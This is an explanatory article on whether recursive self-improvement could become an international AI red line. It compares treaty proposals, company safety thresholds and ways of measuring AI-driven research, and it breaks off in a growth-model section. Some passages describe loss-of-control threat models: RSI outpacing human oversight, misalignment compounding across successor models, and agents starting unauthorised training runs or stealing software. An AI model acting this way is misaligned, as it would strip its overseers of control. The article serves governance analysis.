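# Can Recursive Self-Improvement Serve as an International Red Line for AI?

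## What is recursive self-improvement, and who wants a red line on it?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. For decades the idea was speculation about the far future. In 2026 leading AI companies began to describe it as something they might reach soon, and some scientists, campaigners and officials asked governments to limit it. Several of them want an international red line, a limit that states declare in advance and should respond to if it is crossed. Some strategists would go further. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. Whether RSI can serve as a red line depends on practical questions, such as whether two governments would mean the same thing by it and whether either could tell that the other had started it.

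### The loop

The argument goes back to Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine "could design even better machines", and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the passage and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularising the term RSI. Yudkowsky added the idea of a "seed AI", a first system whose improvements set off all the later ones.

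Good's deduction requires only that the machine be skilled at designing machines, though he assumed it would surpass people at everything else too. A system skilled only at AI research could therefore start the loop while it still lagged behind people in fields such as law or poetry. This is why current discussion places RSI before superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans across the board) and treats it as a likely route to it. The deduction establishes at most that each machine could design a better one, and leaves open how much better and how soon.

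People use "RSI" in public debate for at least three situations. In the mildest, people do the research and AI tools help them. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that for years developers have used one generation of models to write code for the next. If that counts as RSI, the world crossed the line some time ago.

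Automated AI research, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers, is a bigger step. This has already partly happened. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. Anthropic used "leading" to mean that Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, with humans still supervising.

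In the strict sense, RSI is a closed loop, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". It describes a rough sequence in which early chatbots wrote snippets of code for people to paste, coding agents then edited whole files, and present agents run code and hand hours of work to other agents. "Closing the loop" comes next, with no date given. Automated AI research makes RSI possible but doesn't guarantee it. Humans may continue to choose the research directions and judge the results while AI does nearly everything in between, and Anthropic thinks current evidence points towards this outcome. Or the loop may close but lead to little improvement because the gains shrink with every round.

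The companies define RSI differently. Some apply the term to any feedback loop in which AI helps improve models, according to Fortune, while others reserve it for full autonomy. Two laboratories at the same stage could therefore honestly disagree about whether they had reached RSI.

### Why draw a line at this point?

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), by CeSIA and The Future Society, defines red lines as "specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors" that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. It distinguishes limits on what people may do with AI, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons, from limits on what AI systems themselves can do. Recursive self-improvement falls mostly in the second group, though a company also has to choose to set up the loop and pay for the computing power.

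A red line differs from an early-warning threshold, which is a milestone set before it to leave time for preparation. A town on a river might fill sandbags when the water reaches three metres, its early-warning threshold, and evacuate at five, its red line. If the town evacuated at three metres, residents would soon stop obeying the orders, and if it waited until five to fill sandbags, it would be too late. The two are easy to confuse in the case of RSI, because some degree of automated AI research could serve as a warning of RSI, and RSI is itself a warning of superintelligence.

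One reason for singling out RSI is that it would come before superintelligence. A ban that began only at superintelligence would require governments to restrain a system that could already outthink them. The other reason is that human oversight may not keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that RSI "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Campaigners have since used that sentence against the company in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who runs the institute, explains that AI works much faster than people do, so research speeds up as AI takes over more of it. Human checking does not speed up to match. Anthropic already has this problem on a small scale, because Claude now produces code faster than the staff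 can review it.

Another worry is misalignment, when a system's goals or behaviour depart from what its developers intended. Today's models rarely show it, but Anthropic's researchers warn that these rare faults "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. They also consider it possible that the models will be well enough aligned, and good enough at research, to solve the problem themselves or to stop if they cannot.

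Some advocates make stronger claims. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, writes that the innovation timeline will shrink from months "to literally seconds", but gives no evidence for the figure. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own account, in which the supply of computing power, along with more efficient ways of using it, would set the pace once humans no longer did. A red line on RSI would also have a real drawback. RSI is a way of doing research, not a harm in itself like a nerve-gas attack, and Anthropic expects systems with this skill to apply it to other sciences, including medicine. A state that forbids RSI gives up some of those benefits to avoid a danger that would come later, and it must persuade other states to do the same.

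### What a working line needs

Any red line between states, on AI or on anything else, has to meet five conditions if it is to work.

1. It needs a definition, so that the parties agree on what counts as crossing: a speed limit of 50 km/h settles arguments that "drive sensibly" would start.
2. It needs observable signs that people outside can detect: a ban on smoking in a railway carriage holds up because the other passengers can smell the smoke.
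3. It needs enough warning time between the signs and the harm: the bells at a level crossing ring before the train arrives.
4. It needs an accepted judge: two football teams that disagree about whether the ball crossed the goal line still play on after the referee's decision.
5. It needs a response tied to it, known beforehand: drivers feed the parking meter because they know about the fine.

People close to the subject have independently arrived at parts of this list. Anthropic's researchers write that a credible pause in AI development has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The Global Call's organisers want any treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent oversight body. Neither proposal mentions warning time, which is odd because people in the field worry most about speed. Anthropic's usefully adds a condition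 for lifting the pause, since states may be more willing to stop at a red line if they know what would let them start again.

### From Beijing to the General Assembly

The earliest of the main proposals came from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) series. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines. The relevant one, headed "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", is that AI systems must not be able to replicate or improve themselves unless people explicitly give both "approval and assistance". The other four concern power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and deception of designers or regulators about the other red lines.

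The Beijing wording covers what a system is "able to" do, so a model that could improve itself is over the line even if nobody has ever let it try. The wording also requires both "approval and assistance", so a fully automated research programme would still be forbidden if a manager approved it but nobody assisted. The scientists also put the burden on developers to show that their systems will not cross the lines. They asked for domestic registration of large models and training runs, and for methods of testing the lines to be ready before there was any meaningful risk of a crossing.

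The Global Call followed in September 2025, when the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations. More than 300 prominent figures have now signed it, urging governments "to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI", with robust enforcement, "by the end of 2026". The campaign endorses no particular line and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats, but its examples include a ban on developing or deploying "systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

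The organisers attribute this example to the consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but its wording differs from the Beijing statement. It adds "significantly", so someone would have to decide how much improvement is significant, and it drops "assistance". A company could therefore comply with the Global Call's example while violating the Beijing statement, if its board authorised the closed loop and its security kept the system from running it without authorisation. The companies nearest to RSI would presumably enter it deliberately and with authorisation, so the Global Call's looser version might cover only accidents and escapes.

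The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported that there was no agreement on 7 September 2026, four months before the deadline. Later that month, campaigners were still asking governments to open negotiations. The organisers had also described a more modest outcome for 2026, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing ministers launching them. Either would be a start on a treaty but would fall far short of the operational limits in the Call.

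### The companies and their employees

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", where "frontier" means the most advanced models. They expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The paper proposes no red line, and its proposal would forbid nothing on the day it took effect. The mechanisms it describes do not exist yet, and no one has defined when they would be used.

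Critics doubted Anthropic's motive for the warning. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down", the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. He put the chance of any slowdown at zero. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days before, and a warning about the power of a company's own product can also serve as advertising. Goldstein, who took the warning seriously and read it as a call for arms control, noted that the word "China" never appears in it. These complaints about Anthropic are fair, but they don't undermine its description of what a pause would require, which makes a pause look less likely than most of its critics' writing does.

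In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argue that competition puts pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone, and that nobody currently has the means to slow everyone together. In a personal comment alongside the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI uses the analogy of "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" to describe the moment when AI's ability to create better AI becomes critical.

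The request concerns the speed of AI development, so it is compatible with full automation of AI research, provided that this happens slowly enough for security and oversight to keep up. The signatories ask for a way to slow down but don't say when it should be used. That omission probably helped bring together so many people from rival firms, but it leaves out everything that would make the request a red line.

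### The United Nations and civil society

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for agreed red lines and independent verification in a speech on 7 September 2026. A week later he sent an open letter to states and AI developers. He wrote that voluntary self-regulation by the companies was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026). He objected to any company deciding "by itself which risks the world must accept". He wanted the countries that host these companies to make them report serious incidents and carry out human rights checks, and he wanted their models' capabilities verified.

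Türk's request on RSI was more specific. According to *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026), he urged countries to press companies to limit its use immediately, until the research to make it safe has been done. This request targets the use of RSI, regardless of what the models can do. It is also a moratorium that would end once the research is complete, unlike the Beijing rule, which has no expiry. But someone would have to declare the research complete, and most of the people best placed to judge that are employed by the companies under the limit.

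The statement closest to an RSI red line dates from 24 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. CeSIA (the French Center for AI Safety), The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect drafted it. In the *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026), they urge governments to "limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely". They object that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and want governments to use those limits to develop "a common, independently verified threshold". They also welcome the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which more than 27 heads of state and government had signed that week, and want it to lead to negotiations.

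Their other demands cover much of what such a threshold would need. An independent authority would have the power to enforce the rules, and outside auditors, not the companies, would decide what to test and would publish the results. Governments would prepare an international response to crises, including ways to shut systems down. Developers would have to show that models they use only internally are safe, which matters because RSI would happen inside a company before the public saw any product of it. But the drafters do not say how much automation counts as RSI or what evidence would show that it "can be done safely", and they set no early-warning threshold.

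By November, some campaigners had moved from calling for limits on RSI to calling for a stop to it. Aguirre called on Anthropic to "immediately stop the drive for RSI" and to push for laws binding its competitors to do the same. The Future of Life Institute overstated the consensus when it introduced that appeal with the claim that "experts agree" the pursuit of RSI will rapidly create uncontrollable systems. Many experts do fear this, but Thickstun regards a mild kind of RSI as nothing new, and Anthropic's researchers list loss of control as one of several possible outcomes.

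### An act, an ability or a pace

These texts share a vocabulary but limit different things. The Beijing scientists limit an ability, as does the Global Call in its example, while Türk and the September drafters would restrict an act. Anthropic and the company employees are concerned with pace.

Two hypothetical laboratories show how these proposals differ. In the first, AI does all the research without human help, while the directors approve each new model in writing and hold progress to last year's rate. This laboratory breaks the Beijing rule, which requires human assistance as well as approval. It complies with the Global Call's example if its controls are sound, and it gives the employees who asked for pacing little reason to object. In the second, human scientists choose every research question and AI does the rest, tripling the rate of progress. This laboratory follows the Beijing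 rule but produces the acceleration that the employees fear. A diplomat seeking all these groups' support for a ban on "RSI" would find that they had endorsed different bans. Inspectors would also need different evidence for each ban. They would check records of what a company ran to enforce a ban on an act, test the model to enforce a ban on an ability, and compare progress over months or years to enforce a limit on pace.

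Salvaggio raises a more basic objection by questioning what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Salvaggio argues that models have improved most at tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training can reward correct ones. This does not show that they are improving at everything else a researcher does. A closed loop with no new source of judgement may amplify its own output, like a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker. As evidence, Salvaggio describes a test in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers by human researchers. The agents managed the engineering but kept following approaches that had clearly failed.

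Results of that kind date quickly, and Anthropic answers the general point by saying that most progress in AI comes from patient trial and error and very little from inspiration. But this doesn't resolve the question about the "self". When Claude writes the code that trains its successor, it improves the company's whole system of models, software, chips, data and staff, while the old Claude stays the same. Read literally, a rule against an AI that "improves itself" would therefore miss the most likely form of RSI. The Beijing scientists seem to have seen this, because they extended their rule to the creation of "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The Global Call's shorter example does not include this extension. Even the Beijing version leaves drafters with hard cases, such as a model that designs better chips for its successors, or one that improves a different company's models.

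## Where exactly would the line be drawn?

A treaty against RSI would need a sentence stating what counts as RSI. Drafters have four main ways to write it:

- (a) *The no-human line:* no human takes part in the research loop.
- (b) *The replacement line:* AI is able to replace a company's researchers, whether or not the company lets it.
- (c) *The share line:* AI does more than a stated share of the research work.
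- (d) *The pace line:* progress runs at a stated multiple of an earlier pace.

We can see how each would apply by imagining a laboratory where an AI system proposes, runs and judges every experiment. It starts 500 experiments a day, and an employee looks at each one for four seconds before approving it, so humans contribute about 33 minutes a day to the research. Most people who worry about RSI would want a red line to cover this laboratory.

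Real companies are not far from this imaginary laboratory. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models. AI systems ran the experiments, but humans still directed them, whereas the employee in the imaginary laboratory directs nothing.

### When is a human in the loop?

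The no-human line follows the strict sense of RSI, in which the loop runs "without human involvement" (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026, *How to govern self-improving AI*). Read literally, the line does not cover the imaginary laboratory, because its employee is involved. A company can therefore evade the line by involving one person for half an hour each day.

The obvious fix is to require meaningful human involvement. The Beijing rule already requires human approval and assistance, but Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, point out that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear". A treaty could set a minimum time for each approval or require reviewers to reject some proposals, but an employee could comply without reviewing anything, by leaving the screen open for longer or rejecting one proposal in twenty at random. A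 low rejection rate is also weak evidence of careless review, since the proposals may be good.

A better test would borrow from airport security, where scanners sometimes show staff a false image of a weapon in a passenger's bag and supervisors count how many the staff notice. Inspectors could similarly slip faulty experiments into the reviewer's queue. A reviewer who spends four seconds on each experiment would miss nearly all the faulty ones. The test would measure whether the reviewer could stop something dangerous, which is the reason for having one. But it would be hard to run, because inspectors would need access to the company and enough expertise to invent faults that a specialist might miss.

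Commercial pressure would work against a rule requiring a human in the loop. A professor quoted in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) said that once AI can run complete research cycles, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will do everything they can to remove people. Companies that had to keep a human in the loop would still have a strong incentive to make that person's review quick.

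The no-human line can also cover too much, depending on which steps count as part of the loop. In AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, the Gemini model writes candidate algorithms, automated tests score them, and the best go forward to the next round. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "When AI starts building itself", notes that Google applied the method to data-centre scheduling, chip design and AI training. Nobody needs to take part between rounds, although people set the goal and decide what to do with the result. AlphaEvolve therefore crossed the line in 2025 if the loop includes only the search, but if it includes the whole company, no developer will cross the line until it has no human managers left.

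### Ordinary software that improves itself

Dropping the human from the definition and banning "self-improvement" as such would make matters worse. A participant in the interviews by Field and colleagues gave the example of a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into instructions a processor can run. Many compilers also make the code run faster, and many can compile themselves. An improved compiler can therefore produce a faster version of itself from its own source code. This is literally self-improvement, and programmers have relied on it for decades. But if the faster compiler translates the same source code again, it produces the same program as before, because it has no further improvements to make.

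The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, from the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, defines RSI as requiring a change that makes the system "meaningfully more capable", after which the improved version must make further improvements. A compiler fails the second requirement. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, who directs the institute's AI security research, asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Looking at configurations makes sense because the same model can be a coding assistant at one company and run a closed self-improvement loop at another.

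The institute's definition is still open to dispute. "Meaningfully", like "significantly" in the Global Call, sets no clear threshold. The requirement of further improvements excludes compilers but not current AI development, in which each generation of models already helps build the next. OpenAI said in February 2026 that its GPT-5.3-Codex model had played an important part in its own creation, and Huxiu explains that early versions helped monitor and debug the training. Huxiu classifies all public cases so far as partial or weak RSI.

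These cases are hard to sort because the change is gradual. AI research includes writing code, running experiments, reading the results and choosing what to try next. AI takes over these tasks at different times, and usually does each one under close supervision before doing it alone. In 17 of the 25 interviews, researchers described roughly this progression, starting with coding. One of them, who works at a leading AI company, objected to the "all or nothing view" that RSI is absent today and that somebody will one day get it working. The Institute for Security and Technology also doesn't expect a "single breakthrough moment".

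Because progress towards RSI is gradual, any line will be arbitrary. That alone is no reason to give up on drawing one, since the law sets the age of adulthood at eighteen even though people mature gradually. But unlike age, progress towards RSI has no agreed measure.

### Ability, share and pace

The imaginary laboratory crosses the replacement line if its AI does research as well as people would, but not, perhaps rightly, if the AI does it badly. A company also crosses this line if it has a model that could replace its researchers, even if it keeps them all at work. That is useful for early warning, because a company will usually have such a model before it relies on one.

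Researchers' jobs change, which makes it difficult to judge whether AI could replace them. As AI takes over routine work, people move to whatever it cannot yet do, so it may never seem able to replace the current staff, even after it has taken over everything they did two years earlier. Conversely, in the imaginary laboratory where the only remaining researcher clicks a button, a very simple program could replace the whole staff. Drafters would have to define the line by the work that researchers did in a particular year. Even then, nobody could be sure that AI could replace a whole research staff until a company had tried it.

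The share line's percentage is harder to check than it looks, because it depends on what one counts. In the imaginary laboratory, AI does all the work if one counts experiments and none of it if one counts approvals. Real figures vary in the same way. Salvaggio cites Anthropic's disclosure that by May 2026 Claude had written 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, yet by Anthropic's September count Claude was leading only 26% of its model research and development. The company would have exceeded a 50% limit on the first measure but not on the second.

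Counting the hours AI works would not help draw the line. Ginns and colleagues report that agent workdays per researcher at OpenAI rose elevenfold in five months. A company could cross a limit on AI's share of working time by running more agents, and drop back below it by running fewer, without learning anything new. A high share may not matter much either, since people still run banks even though computers do practically all the arithmetic.

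The pace line targets what people fear most, progress too fast to control. It covers the imaginary laboratory only if the laboratory makes fast progress. The laboratory can automate everything and stay legal if its AI mostly wastes computing power on bad ideas. The line may also cover a company of human scientists who had a good year or bought twice as many chips. To exclude such companies, drafters must add that AI caused the acceleration, and somebody must then separate AI's effect from everything else that changed. METR, an independent evaluator, attempted this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain how to interpret the evidence.

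The earlier pace used for comparison also needs a fixed date. If the limit were twice the previous year's pace, a laboratory that became 1.5 times as fast each year would reach almost 3.4 times its original pace after three years without ever crossing the line. A fixed baseline would solve this for established companies, but a laboratory founded in 2026 would have no earlier pace of its own to compare with.

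### What the companies have written

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a voluntary safety framework with thresholds for AI research. The main texts are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (revised twice in 2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026). Their thresholds are paraphrased below.

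| Developer | What crosses the threshold | Kind of line |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Replacement (weak form) |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist | Replacement |
| OpenAI, "Critical" (alternative) | AI brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months | Pace |
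| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost | Replacement |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Pace |
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Replacement |
| Anthropic (alternative) | AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research | Pace |

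The three companies base their thresholds on what their models can do and how fast AI is advancing, and none uses the no-human line or the share line. Much of the public debate, by contrast, is about whether a human is still involved. All three companies would have to assess the imaginary laboratory on its results, so it could stay below every threshold in the table if its research was mediocre.

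The numbers don't match either. If AI tripled a company's rate of progress, the company would be over Anthropic's threshold but under OpenAI's fivefold one. Whether it was over Google DeepMind's would depend on the meaning of "substantially". Anthropic's cost condition also means that a company could cross the threshold without any change in its models. This would happen if an AI workforce could replace the researchers for six times their cost and the price of computing then fell by a third.

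The current version of OpenAI's framework reduced its capability levels to two and made AI self-improvement a separate category. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as able to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as able to open new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability, and also during development if the capability is Critical, which would cover a closed loop. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after its Astra model came near the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

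Google DeepMind sees the danger in "models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress", which could lead to other powerful models being built or spread unsafely. The September 2025 revision of its safety framework extended its safety reviews for AI research to large-scale internal use of models. The reviews had previously focused on public releases, so a company could have largely avoided them by keeping its best research model to itself.

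Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research most often and explained the changes most fully. It added the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025, with a lower level for AI that could fully automate entry-level research and a higher one for AI that could dramatically speed up progress. By February 2026, Anthropic admitted that it was "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a new model had reached the lower level, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It rewrote the whole policy later that month.

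The new version described AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers found this ambiguous because it could mean twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. Research also depends on computing power, so doubling researchers' productivity might not double the rate at which models improve. In April Anthropic settled on twice the progress.

In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Because this progress compounds, twice the normal rate means two such years of progress in one, or a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase. Rates are compared by their logarithms, so doubling the yearly increase from ninefold to 18-fold would raise the rate to only about 1.3 times normal (log 18 ÷ log 9 ≈ 1.3).

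The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which AI greatly speeds up research but something else, such as a chip shortage, slows it by as much, so overall progress stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might well continue without accelerating. That reasoning is fair as a forecast, but it makes the threshold depend on the chip supply. A company could automate nearly all its research and remain under the threshold until the shortage ended, when progress might speed up sharply with little warning.

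In the same revision, Anthropic wrote that the threshold should capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The text now covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026, largely on expectations about future models. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic. Crossing the threshold calls for strong security, close monitoring of internal AI work and, if a risk report is heavily redacted, an outside review, but it does not oblige the company to stop. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in certain cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

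### An attempt by experts from several countries

Companies write these thresholds for themselves. At a two-day workshop, 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking tried to write some that would apply to every leading developer. Clymer and colleagues, who organised the workshop and come from Chinese and Western institutions, report general agreement on two thresholds.

A laboratory crosses the group's automation threshold if losing its AI agents would reduce its research output more than losing half of its software engineers and researchers. Suppose a laboratory produces 100 units of research a year, but would produce 60 without the agents and 70 without half the staff. It has crossed the threshold, because losing the agents would reduce output by 40 units and losing the staff would reduce it by 30. This is an ingenious way to measure AI's share of the work, because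 it compares contributions to output rather than lines of code or hours worked. The imaginary laboratory where people approve experiments clearly crosses the threshold, since research there would stop without the AI and barely change if half of those people left. The weakness is that both figures have to be estimates, since no company will lay off half its researchers to measure the effect.

The group's acceleration threshold covers AI agents that could improve themselves or other systems to a catastrophic level within about a year. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents would have to do this with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with no more help than a few people with ordinary technical skills could give. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody may ever cross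 this threshold. It defines the danger more precisely than most definitions of RSI do, but a developer could confirm that its agents had crossed it only by predicting what they would achieve over the next year.

Four recommendations accompany the thresholds. Before AI automates most of their research, developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and shown to be safe, and they should be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. Before AI can dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic capabilities, developers should be ready to tell their home governments quickly about any catastrophic risks, and to stop outsiders, insiders and the AI systems themselves from stealing the software. Requiring thorough understanding comes closest to solving the rubber-stamp problem, because someone who approves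 an experiment in four seconds may know that it took place but cannot understand it. The paper also warns developers not to rely on AI to judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it.

The workshop did not set a red line, however. Its thresholds are "communication tools, not triggers for action", meant to set deadlines for preparation. Most of the safety practices would take more than two years to prepare, according to the April 2025 paper.

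### Does a clearer line miss the danger?

Some researchers doubt that a more precise line would help. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 AI researchers they had invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

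The participants were split over red lines, but almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent. The paper breaks the split down by affiliation, leaving out people who expressed no clear view. The groups are small, and ten participants were recruited through personal contacts and recommendations, so the breakdown is weak evidence of what company researchers or academics in general believe. Affiliation made a clearer difference to what participants expected. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. Two researchers at non-profits, one of whom works on forecasting, shared the doubts about red lines, so those doubts did not come only from people with a commercial interest in avoiding red lines.

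The main objection, as the forecaster put it, is that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but gives inspectors nothing to measure. If the ban instead covered models that score above 90% on some test of AI research, inspectors could measure the score, but the ban could cover a harmless model trained to pass the test or miss a dangerous one that scores 85%.

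A company researcher added that any threshold set early would look "pretty silly" later. There is already some support for this. If governments had agreed in early 2025 to act once AI wrote half of a company's code, Anthropic would have crossed their line by May 2026. Yet in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. Those governments would have acted too early. But waiting for a better definition is also risky. A former company researcher told the interviewers that red lines set too late are "useless when you actually need them".

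Another former company researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is a reasonable defence of simple rules, because a supervisor who exercises judgement may notice more but can also be persuaded, and AI companies are well placed to persuade them.

### A definition that could work

The drink-driving limit is useful even though it measures blood alcohol rather than how badly someone drives, and some people are unsafe below it. It works because alcohol tracks the danger fairly well, the police can measure it, and the only practical way for a driver to get under the limit is to be less drunk. Companies should likewise be able to stay behind a red line for RSI only by becoming safer. A line that prohibits RSI only when no human is involved fails this test, because a company could comply by hiring someone to click a button, without making anyone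 safer.

Huxiu's article has the best material for such a line, proposing five levels with increasingly strict rules. Ordinary research assistance would need no special limits. AI that automatically optimises towards a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs. AI that forms its own hypotheses and modifies a model's structure would face limits on its resources and compulsory outside tests. A company whose AI did most of the research would need a licence and continuous audits. At full recursive self-improvement, unsupervised development would in principle be forbidden, and every experiment would need the highest security and a joint international evaluation.

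A scale of this kind suits a gradual change, because the lower levels can serve as early-warning thresholds and only the last has to be a red line. The boundaries between the levels are still vague, and "most of the research" raises the counting problem again. But the article also proposes splitting the loop so that no single system controls every stage, including the evaluation of its own changes. This rule depends on who does each job, which is easier to establish than a percentage, and following it would make a company safer. Two copies of one model could still share the same blind spots, so having a second AI system evaluate the changes would not be enough.

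Drafters could combine these ideas into one definition. A developer crosses the red line when AI systems propose, run and judge the research behind a new model, the developer puts that model to work on the next one, and the people responsible cannot catch serious faults that inspectors plant. The imaginary laboratory crosses this line as soon as it puts its new model to work. Using a compiler does not cross it, and neither does a company that gives its human scientists more chips. A company that could replace its researchers with AI but hasn't would not cross it either, though it would have crossed an early-warning threshold based on ability. The pace of progress could provide another warning if a company had automated more than its records showed.

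Drafters would still have to decide how many planted faults the reviewers must catch. A threshold of nine out of ten would be as arbitrary as any blood-alcohol limit, but diplomats have more practice negotiating numbers than agreeing on a definition of "self".

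## When does AI research done by AI start to compound?

A company could hand all its research to AI and then see progress slow down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes full automation of AI research from self-sustaining progress. Progress is self-sustaining when AI can keep it accelerating without any more staff, chips or other outside inputs. I. J. Good, by contrast, thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

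Imagine a fully automated mine where robots dig up metal and the owner uses it to build more robots. The robots take the easy ore first, so each new tonne lies deeper than the last. The mine grows faster and faster if each tonne of metal makes enough robots to outweigh the extra depth. Otherwise, growth fades, even though robots still do all the work.

AI research also has easy discoveries that get used up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which developers can discover only once. In the paper's model, progress can run away without full automation. Humans always keep some of the tasks, but their share can shrink fast enough for progress to run away anyway. A red line at full automation could therefore come too late, or nothing dramatic could happen after it is crossed.

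### A model of the loop

Most attempts to work out which would happen use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. It has two main quantities. A is the level of software, measured so that doubling A means getting the same results from half the computing power. E is research effort, roughly the number of researchers at work. The speed at which software improves is then

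dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If it were 0.5, a company would need four times as many researchers to double its pace. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of software, E^λ × A^(−β). If β is 1, the percentage growth that the same researchers achieve halves each time software doubles.

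While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, E grows with A, because a model that needs half the computing power can run as twice as many copies on the same chips. Replacing E with a constant times A makes the growth rate of software proportional to A^(λ−β). Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ ÷ β, called the returns to research. If r is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next one and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady percentage rate, and if r is below 1, its percentage growth rate falls.

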